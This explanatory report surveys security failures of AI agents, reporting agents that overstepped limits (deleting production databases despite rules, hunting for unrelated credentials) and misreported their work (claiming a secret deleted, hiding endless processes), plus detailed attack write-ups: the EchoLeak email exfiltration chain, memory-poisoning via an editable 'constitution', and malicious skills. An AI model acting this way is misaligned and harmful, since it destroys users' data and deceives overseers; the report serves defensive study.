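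The testers worked in a test environment where a deletion would have done them no harm, and programmers protecting their own company's data might read more closely. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that work longer without interruption are more useful to its customers. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Constant prompts also give programmers a reason to turn them off, and many have. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Among people who use the command-line version, 43% have rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

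Approval seems to work better when requests are rare and cover a whole decision. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but they do show that people read the plans. Someone who clicks "approve" 50 times an hour may satisfy a rule requiring human oversight without preventing much harm.

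### What automatic screening misses

Before launching auto mode, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

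The second look makes the product bearable to use. Auto mode blocked about 40 of the 10,000 employee actions, and without the second look it would have blocked about 850, most of them harmless. But the second look also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

The 17% figure is the closest to Lemkin's case, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, the screening model might treat this as permission to overwrite the history of those changes. An explicit freeze should be easier to judge than a vague request, though none of the published tests measures this directly.

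Screening has improved since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones the screening model missed. After Anthropic gave the model more information about the environment it was protecting, its miss rate on these actions fell from 12% to 7%. Results depend heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

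Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The value of the screening therefore depends on what it replaces. It is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all the prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reads every command. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with its study of testers, as long as such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

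### The PocketOS deletion

A similar accident happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a company using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted as lifeof_jer. He reported that the agent had deleted the production database and its attached backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting company Railway.

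The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential failed. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, and searched for a token that would let it do so. Bubbles reports that the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete production storage. Railway did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data.

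The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about some of these details because they come from the agent's own explanation. It also notes that PocketOS eventually got its data back.

As at Replit, the agent broke an explicit rule, this time one against destructive actions. But PocketOS already had a separate test environment. The separation failed because the agent could reach a credential for the live system. Replit's current design, which denies the agent any write access to production, would have done better if it had applied to this database. It would not help a company that leaves a powerful token for an outside service in its files.

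Claude Code's screening might well have stopped the deletion, but PocketOS was running Claude inside Cursor, where that screening doesn't apply. Its rules cover searching for unused credentials and destroying data, and one of Anthropic's examples is an agent that hit a login error and started looking through files for other tokens.

A sandbox would have helped only if it blocked connections to Railway, and PocketOS might easily have approved those because it hosted its product there. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have been more reliable. The web version of Claude Code keeps the credentials for a programmer's code repository outside the sandbox, and a separate program attaches them only after checking what the agent is trying to do. PocketOS would have needed the same arrangement for its Railway token, or a token that could only manage web addresses.

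Railway has since added a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The delay gives customers time to reverse a deletion whether an agent, an employee or a thief with a stolen token requested it.

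## EchoLeak, a data leak through Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. It let an outsider extract internal data by sending one employee an email. Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found the flaw and published it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

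Nobody seems to have used EchoLeak in a real attack, so the evidence is a demonstration by researchers. The case is still instructive because Microsoft had protections at several points and the researchers got past all of them.

### How an outsider's email reached Copilot

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's Microsoft systems and adds to the prompt whatever looks relevant. The search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to the researchers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

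Only employees can use Copilot, but it searches their mailboxes, among other places, and anyone can email them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study based on public information, assumes an attacker with no account or inside access. The attack is "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, but they do have to ask Copilot something that brings the email into the prompt.

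Copilot would retrieve an email about one subject for only a few questions. Ravia's team therefore wrote a long email covering many ordinary workplace subjects, so that some section would match the user's question. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

Microsoft also had a classifier, a model trained to recognise planted instructions and keep them out of the prompt. The researchers got past it by wording the email as if its instructions were for the employee, without mentioning AI. Such emails are hard to filter because a lot of normal business mail also tells the reader to do something.

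Microsoft's classifier was probably not unusually weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that fixed attacks got past four input filters 0 to 26% of the time, and adaptive attacks 71 to 94% of the time (cited in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*).

Once the email was in the prompt, its instructions directed the model to the most sensitive information there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company steers the model towards data from inside it. It is an example of what David C calls a confusable deputy. The attacker could get only what was in the prompt at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the files Copilot had fetched. But if an employee had asked about a confidential project, those files would have included confidential papers.

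### How the data could leave

Copilot had no tool for sending email, so the researchers used its answers to get data out. A web address can carry data, because whoever runs a website sees the full address that each visitor requests. If Copilot's answer included a link to the attacker's website with a secret in the address, an employee who clicked it would send the secret to the attacker.

Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing the same link. The researchers then replaced the link with an image. Browsers load images automatically, so no click was needed.

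Another protection blocked the image at first. The Copilot page let the browser contact only approved sites, which would not include an attacker's server. The researchers searched the approved sites for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker. A service in Teams worked without an invitation. The browser could contact Teams, which would then contact the attacker's server and pass on the secret.

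The email also included a request that Copilot not cite it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Google treats the display of an agent's answer as a critical security boundary, because a trusted application may be showing text that an attacker has influenced. This boundary is easy to miss, since a company that checked Copilot's tools would have found none for sending messages and might have concluded that Copilot could not communicate with outsiders.

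### Severity, the fix and what customers could have done

Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5. The lower score is based on the assumption that the damage stays within the vulnerable product and affects only confidentiality.

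STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), a page on a Copilot flaw from October 2025, shows how such a flaw can reach a severity score of 9.3. That score is based on the assumptions that the damage spreads beyond Copilot and that the attacker may also alter some data. Neither score accounts for what a particular company keeps in its mailboxes, so a customer can't tell from the score alone how much it stood to lose.

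Ravia's team reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers in May. In its advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft says that customers do not need to take any action and that nobody exploited the flaw. The second claim is Microsoft's own finding, but Microsoft was probably better placed to check than its customers because the stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service.

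The researchers' statements differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, attributes the attack to Copilot's default configuration and mentions that companies can exclude outside email or use data-protection labels. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. If customers didn't have those options earlier, that may explain the difference.

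Reddy and Gujral also compare possible remedies, but only in theory. They expect that labeling outside text would help against the planted instructions without stopping the automatic leak, while strict limits on what the browser may load would stop the leak.

Gruss, of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that the long-term fix is to fundamentally redesign how people build agents. CaMeL is one such redesign. Aim Security sells protection for agents, so it benefits if people think the problem is large.

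### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

EchoLeak depended on three features that many companies would want in an assistant. It needed Copilot to read outside mail, search internal documents and display images. The attacker's text reached the model through an outside email, the internal documents held most of the data worth stealing, and loading an image sent that data out automatically.

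On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025), in a blog note that shares Ravia's title, described EchoLeak as an extended version of leaks already found in a dozen products. Five days later, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out the combination as a general warning. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
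- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

Willison argues that the only reliable protection for people who combine tools themselves is to avoid having all three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this and on a similar rule for Google's Chromium browser. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

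- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a file, a booking or a setting. This makes the rule broader than the trifecta, which covers only data theft. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta wants its actions to get human approval or another reliable check.

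| Agent | Untrusted content | Private data or sensitive systems | Outside communication or changes | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot before the fix | Yes, outside email | Yes, mail, files and chats | Yes, through images in answers | All three, so an attacker could steal data | Needs supervision |
| Agent that only browses public pages | Yes, any page | No | Yes, through page requests | Two of three | Within the rule |
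| Agent that only drafts text offline | Only if the user supplies it | Only if the user supplies it | No | At most two | Within the rule |

The browsing agent could send data out through the addresses it requests, but it has no secrets to send unless the user types some into their request. The drafting agent could see both a confidential contract and a hostile attachment but would have no way to send the contract anywhere.

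Copilot's row is easy to fill in now that the researchers have published the attack. Microsoft had built the link filter and the list of approved sites to stop data from leaving, so in 2024 it could have answered "no" in that column in good faith. Applying the rules would have revealed the danger only to someone who assumed those protections might fail.

### Harm with only two properties

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He noted that adding an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

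Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can therefore make only changes that have little effect on the user's security, such as those in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram.

The reply makes the rule consistent, but a deployer still has to decide which systems are sensitive. A shared folder of delivery dates may seem harmless until the purchasing team starts using it to place orders.

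An agent that has A and B but no way to act can still mislead its user. Suppose a supplier's email causes the purchasing agent to report a false bank account number. The manager then makes the payment herself, without the agent contacting anyone outside. Meta counts misinformation in an answer among the less serious results of prompt injection, but here it could cost more than a leaked file.

The rule also allows agents that combine B and C. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems as long as it processes only trusted data. The agent that deleted Lemkin's database had access to live data and could change it, and nothing suggests that untrusted content played a part, so it could have satisfied the Rule of Two at the time. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that least privilege still applies.

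### Assistants that need all three

The purchasing agent reads suppliers' emails, consults the company's contracts and sends replies, so it has all three properties. Meta's example of an email agent suggests three ways to remove one:

- **Accept mail only from trusted senders.** The agent then can't deal with new suppliers, and a familiar supplier may forward a hostile attachment without knowing it.
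- **Give the agent no sensitive data.** It then can't check the contract that the supplier is asking about.
- **Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has approved the draft.** This keeps most of the agent's usefulness, but a supplier who plants an instruction may already be on the list of trusted recipients.

How well approval works depends on how carefully people check what they approve, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings blindly and that approval is poorly suited to background work. It is researching whether other agents could do some of this checking.

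An agent can also change its properties during a task. In Meta's example, it first searches the internet without access to internal systems. Before it opens those systems, it loses the ability to communicate, and it cannot switch back. This would work for researching a supplier and then comparing the results with a contract, but not for a conversation in which the agent has to keep replying.

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, has a logged-out mode that removes property B by giving the agent no access to the user's accounts. Willison likes this mode but thinks it's unfair to make ordinary users decide when the logged-in mode is safe to use.

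### What a connector adds

Connectors give an agent access to other services, and many use a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Willison warns that the protocol encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A company might add one connector for its files and another for web search. Each is reasonable alone, but together they could give the agent all three properties without the company noticing.

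A single connector can be enough to leak data. The official connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

A tool may be able to do more than its name suggests. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a September 2025 attack on Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents. Hidden text in a PDF could make Notion's agent send out client data through its web search tool, because the tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. Notion also let users decide whether to enable connectors to services such as Gmail and GitHub, though Willison thinks users were unlikely to understand the threat.

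Meta suggests that tools declare which of the three properties they have, so that software can block a dangerous combination or ask for approval. This would help a deployer who has never heard of the rule, but it would not stop data from leaving by a route that the tool's maker has overlooked.

Lists of approved sites have the same weakness. Two other products, like Copilot, checked the destination and still let data out. Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, allowed images from a web domain that had expired, and researchers who registered the domain received customers' contact data. Google's coding tool Antigravity approved by default a site that lets anyone record incoming requests.

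### Leaks in 2026

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, disclosed on 15 June 2026, a year after EchoLeak. The attack affected Copilot's Enterprise Search. One click on a specially made link could let an attacker steal an employee's emails, meeting details, internal files and one-time login codes.

SearchLeak combined three flaws. The first let text in a link's address become a prompt for Copilot. The other two were more familiar web vulnerabilities, one in how the page displayed content and one in how a server made requests. The Next Web reported that link-screening tools were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address.

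In EchoLeak, the attacker's text came from the mailbox, but in SearchLeak it came through the prompt. Excluding outside mail from Copilot's searches would therefore not have prevented SearchLeak. Training a model to rank users above retrieved documents would probably not have helped either, if the software treated text from the link as the employee's own request.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data*, a summary of other reports, says nobody had observed a real attack.

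Willison's collection includes three more leaks from 2026, all of which researchers demonstrated:

- **Claude Cowork, January.** Anthropic's general work agent could contact only approved sites, but these included Anthropic's own service for developers. An attacker could make the agent upload the user's files there, to the attacker's account.
- **Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May.** The agent could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain outside images, which leaked data when the user opened them, including links that let an attacker download files.
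- **Claude's chat product, July.** Claude could visit only addresses that came from the user, from its search tool or from pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site where Claude spelled out personal details by choosing which links to follow. It revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

The Copilot Cowork leak shows a limit of Meta's advice about trusted recipients. An agent's own user is about as trusted as a recipient can be, but the attacker could still get data out through a message to that user. Anthropic fixed the chat leak by stopping Claude from following links in the pages it fetches, which also makes Claude less useful for browsing.

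In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests so that a successful injection has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. Fixed rules enforce these limits, so an attacker can't remove them by manipulating the model. Willison approves of the design but thinks its existence suggests that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode is meant for people at higher risk because it makes ChatGPT less useful. So most users will probably leave it off.

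Anthropic is more confident that models can resist the attack itself. In August 2026, it published an article on a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The test used coding agents, so it provides little evidence about Copilot or other workplace assistants.

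Willison would like more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second package before running any tests. This is common practice in programming, but the second package could be malicious and steal whatever data the agent can reach. He has decided to put more effort into running agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

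## OpenClaw, a personal agent with wide access and add-ons from strangers

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it had over 360,000 stars on GitHub, a kind of public bookmark. Only five projects on the site had more.

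### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw's central part is the gateway, a program that runs on the user's machine and connects to apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage and Discord. When a message arrives, the gateway gathers the chat history, the skills and the permitted tools and sends them to a language model, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). The agent can then run commands and programs on the machine. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) note that on a personal computer the agent can by default use every local file, credential and service, which is the ambient authority that Goel warned about.

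OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files. One holds long-term notes, others hold daily logs, and several more hold the agent's personality and operating instructions, which the software adds to every prompt. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. It can also act when nobody has written to it, because the gateway prompts it every 30 minutes to work through a checklist.

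Skills are add-ons that let the agent do new tasks. They are mostly written instructions, sometimes with programs attached, and most skills are written by strangers. Pirch and colleagues found marketplaces offering over a million skills. Once connected to a user's email, OpenClaw has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta from the first day.

### Security decisions move to the user

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers without customers having to do anything, and Replit could change how it stored data for the apps it hosted. An OpenClaw agent on someone's laptop gets a security fix only when its owner installs it. The owner also chooses the model, the machine, the skills and the people who may message the agent.

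A home user therefore does work that a vendor's security team would otherwise do. In an office, an employee who installs OpenClaw without asking may make security decisions for the whole company, since the agent can reach whatever the employee's computer can.

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) says in its OpenClaw deployment guide that individual users are directly responsible for how they use the agent, the security of their data and the consequences. Pirch and colleagues place more of the burden on developers. They argue that an agent should be reasonably secure by default, because stricter settings take expert knowledge.

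Some users leave part of the work of setting up and running OpenClaw to a company. AIIA reports that leading Chinese AI companies and cloud providers widely offer it as a managed service or a one-click installation. A host can apply fixes for all its customers and set stricter defaults, but each customer still decides which accounts to connect.

### Exposed and badly configured installations

The gateway controls who can talk to the agent, so a mistake in its setup can let a stranger give the agent orders. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) lists widespread misconfiguration among OpenClaw's main security problems, along with serious software flaws and unchecked add-ons.

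By late April 2026, OpenClaw had over 100 published vulnerabilities, five critical and 41 of high severity, according to Pirch and colleagues. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that one of them, CVE-2026-25253, involved a parameter in the gateway's web address. The total is high partly because OpenClaw is very popular and many people were looking for flaws in it, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than a product with fewer. But each flaw remains open on every machine whose owner has not updated OpenClaw.

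Sharing one agent among several people is risky even with default settings. In a test by Pirch and colleagues, one approved contact told the agent a secret, and the agent revealed it to another approved contact who asked for it. If a purchasing manager and a temporary colleague used the same OpenClaw agent, the colleague might learn what the manager had told it about a contract just by asking. AIIA recommends separate gateways, credentials and working environments for groups with different levels of trust.

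### Malicious skills

In early 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, and judged 341 of them (about 12%) malicious. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that 335 of these came with professional-looking documentation that told the user to install something else first. On a Mac, this meant pasting a script into the command line. The script downloaded Atomic Stealer, a data-stealing program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

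This trick deceives the user, so training the model to ignore planted instructions does not help if the user pastes in the script. A few other skills worked as advertised but also contained a back door or sent the agent's credentials to an outsider.

At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw responded by adding a way to report skills. Reporting can reduce how long a malicious skill stays available, but only after somebody notices it, and a new account is old enough to publish after a week.

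Later attacks rely less on malicious code. Ox Security, which sells security products, analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. They included skills, ordinary code libraries, and servers for the Model Context Protocol, the connector standard. The company looked for prompt injection and for tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions for the agent in a tool or its description:

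| Share of flagged components | Agent skills | Model Context Protocol servers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | 22% |
| Code that runs during installation or loading | 0% | 16% |

Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the flagged skills. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss these skills, because the attack is written in English. Pirch and colleagues point out a further difficulty, which is that the same skill can lead to different actions at different times, because it describes how to reach a goal and the model chooses which tools to use as it goes along.

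Ox's percentages describe only components that it had already flagged as suspicious, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a user is to pick a malicious skill. Ox also benefits if companies worry about that risk. Koi's 12% is closer to such an estimate, but it covers one marketplace at one point in time, and most of the malicious skills belonged to a single campaign.

A skill can also become malicious after people have installed it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. The findings came from Zenity Labs, part of another security vendor, and were about skills.sh, a different registry from ClawHub. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads, though one person can account for many downloads.

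Comparing each update with the previous version might catch that kind of change. It would do little against the malicious Model Context Protocol servers in Ox's study, since 82% of them were already malicious in the first version Ox saw. Ox also found that 67% of all the servers it studied ran on the publisher's own machines, where outsiders could not check the code. China's Opinions call for closer management of extension tools, but most of the arrangements they describe don't cover a user who downloads a skill from a stranger.

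### Twenty researchers against six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues at Northeastern University and elsewhere, reports the most detailed public test of OpenClaw agents in daily use. In February 2026, they set up six agents and invited other researchers to try to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks.

Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and an email account, and could talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two, called Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' personal files. The study tested a permissive deployment, since each agent could run any command on its machine and edit any file in its workspace.

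The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After several exchanges, it reset its local email setup, which cut off its own access to the mailbox, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website.

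Another researcher invented an urgent deadline and persuaded Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the researcher. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each stopped another agent's mail server from working.

The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to forge an email's sender or to pass on encoded instructions that posed as a system update, and one held out against more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. But a refusal often said little about how an agent would respond to a closely related request:

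| An agent refused to | But an agent agreed to |
|---|---|
| Give the Social Security number in an email | Forward the whole email, with the number in it |
| Obey someone who had changed his display name to the owner's in the same channel | Obey the same person in a new private channel |
| Change a bank account number in stored emails | Show those emails to the person who had asked |
| Follow orders hidden in an image | Follow orders in a shared document that it had helped to write |
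| Move a file for a researcher (Doug) | Move a file for the same researcher (Mira) |

The agents seem to have recognised requests that looked like well-known attacks and helped with most others. Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable understanding of whom the agent serves and what it owes to others. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent.

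A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to believe him, which looked like a success. But they checked his claim by asking whoever was using the owner's Discord account whether they were the real owner, and an impostor would also have said yes.

Shapira and colleagues showed that these failures can happen, but they did not try to measure how often attacks succeed or record every failed attempt. Their results are also not enough to determine how much better a stronger model would do, because the two groups of agents faced different people and requests. Many of the worst failures happened to Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, but Doug and Mira also ran commands for people who had no authority over them.

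### Memory that carries an attack into later sessions

In an ordinary chat, a planted instruction usually stops working when the conversation ends. OpenClaw reloads its saved notes in later sessions, so an instruction that gets into them can keep working. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes the combination of high privileges and lasting memory as especially dangerous.

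One of the *Agents of Chaos* researchers showed how such an attack can unfold:

1. He suggested to Ash that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together.
2. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document itself stayed on GitHub, where the researcher could edit it.
3. He later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down.
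4. He asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution.

Ash then emailed another agent to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server because the researcher had listed them in a table of banned members.

Ash's memory contained nothing harmful when it saved the link. A filter that checked each new note would have passed it, because the malicious text was added later, outside the memory. AIIA recommends limiting what an agent may remember and regularly deleting old memories, which would reduce the time an attack like this has to work. A better defence would be to label whatever the agent fetches through the link as untrusted every time, as CaMeL and FIDES do with outside text.

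Attackers can also change an agent's memory directly. Pirch and colleagues wrote a skill whose script replaced the agent's long-term notes with false ones. The attack worked on OpenClaw with three of the four models they tried and failed with GPT-5.5.

Gaps in memory also made Ash easier to deceive. When the researcher posing as its owner moved to a private channel, Ash could no longer see its earlier suspicions of him. He got it to delete the files that held its memory and personality and to give him administrative access. Storing the owner's permanent Discord user number in the agent's instructions would make this harder, though Shapira and colleagues note that not every messaging service provides a stable identifier.

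### Agents that influence one another

OpenClaw agents also read what other agents write. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that harmful instructions could spread from agent to agent like an infection, and that fixing each agent separately would not remove this risk.

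There is some evidence of the first step. Ash sent another agent the link to its compromised constitution unprompted, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner told Ash that a man with an invented name was planning violence. Within minutes, Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook.

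A person started both cases, and *Agents of Chaos* does not describe a hijacked agent taking over a second agent that then took over a third. The infection Zhang and colleagues describe is plausible, but these tests did not produce it.

Agents can also waste one another's resources. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond whenever the other posted a message, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, a trivial amount and less than CaMeL needed for an average task in the tests with small models. The more serious problem was that Flux set up a scheduled job with no end date to keep checking for messages. In another test, Ash started two programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete, so an owner who saw only that report would not know to look for them.

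Contact between agents can also help. After Mira moved a file for a researcher, Doug warned Mira that the same person had made the same request to both of them and that this looked like manipulation. No person had told the agents to share this information. Mira agreed to be more careful. But two agents that rely on the same evidence can confirm each other's mistakes, as Doug and Mira did when both trusted the owner's Discord account.

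### What operating systems already do

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent with an operating system, the software that manages a computer's programs and files. An operating system is designed to stop even a careless or deceived user from reading other people's files. In their comparison, the language model is the user, skills are programs, and the software that runs the agent is the kernel, the core that enforces the rules. That software should therefore enforce its limits even when an attacker controls the model completely.

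They tested whether OpenClaw and three similar agents do this. They ran 16 attacks, up to three times each, either as an approved contact sending messages or through a malicious skill. A monitor in the operating system recorded what each agent actually did. This is better than trusting the agents' own reports, which were often wrong in *Agents of Chaos*. All four agents ran on the model Qwen3.5-122B:

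| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 |
| NemoClaw | Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a container | 11 of 16 |
| IronClaw | A rewrite that puts security first | 7 of 12 that applied |
| Nanobot | A small core, with its optional sandbox switched on | 7 of 15 that applied |

All four agents sent unsolicited messages to outsiders and let one user read another's data. IronClaw did better partly because it has fewer features to attack, which also makes it less useful to some people.

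Pirch and colleagues think the hardest risk to remove is that language models confuse instructions with data. Operating systems can mark areas of memory as either data or runnable code, but language models have no dependable equivalent. Shapira and colleagues also consider this a fundamental problem, unlike failures that better engineering could fix.

Many of the other attacks should be preventable with techniques that operating systems have used for decades:

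- **Sandboxing** blocked all the attacks it was meant to stop when developers had implemented it fully. Small gaps still let attackers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt.
- **Permissions for each skill** would stop a weather skill from reading email, much as a phone limits its apps. Users may still approve everything, as they do with permission prompts.
- **Network filters** can restrict which sites and contacts an agent may reach. They need to cover every route, including chat messages and commands.
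- **Separate contexts** would show each tool or user only the information it needs. None of the four agents has this, but Pirch and colleagues think it is feasible.
- **Protected logs** would stop a malicious skill from erasing the record of what it did.

Each agent has only some of these protections. Pirch and colleagues think that combining them would make agents safer without new research.

Their results for OpenClaw suggest that the choice of model matters quite a lot, although they argue that it makes little difference to many of the attacks. All 16 attacks worked with Qwen, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and only five with GPT-5.5. However, they did not adapt the failed attacks on OpenClaw to the newer models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret in IronClaw, a simple prompt injection overcame the refusal. A determined attacker could probably get more than five of the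 16 attacks to work against GPT-5.5, so its greater resistance is useful but doesn't replace limits outside the model.

### AIIA's deployment guide

AIIA's guide turns many of these techniques into a checklist for OpenClaw and similar agents. Its sources include three Chinese security notices about OpenClaw from 11 to 13 March 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote it with companies such as Tencent Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. The guide divides the work between users, who run the agent, and providers, who supply or host it:

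| Stage | Users should | Providers should |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Assess the risks, choose where the agent runs and check its permissions | Explain the risks, isolate the agent and keep high-risk tools off by default |
| Use | Review permissions monthly or quarterly and confirm high-risk actions | Announce updates, fix vulnerabilities and offer a way back to an earlier version |
| Retirement | Save needed data, revoke credentials and keep important logs for at least six months | Remove all running services and cloud resources |

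Most security work on agents doesn't cover how to retire them. A retired agent may leave behind working keys to email, chat and cloud accounts. AIIA advises users to list every key, revoke it, and then try using it to make sure it no longer works.

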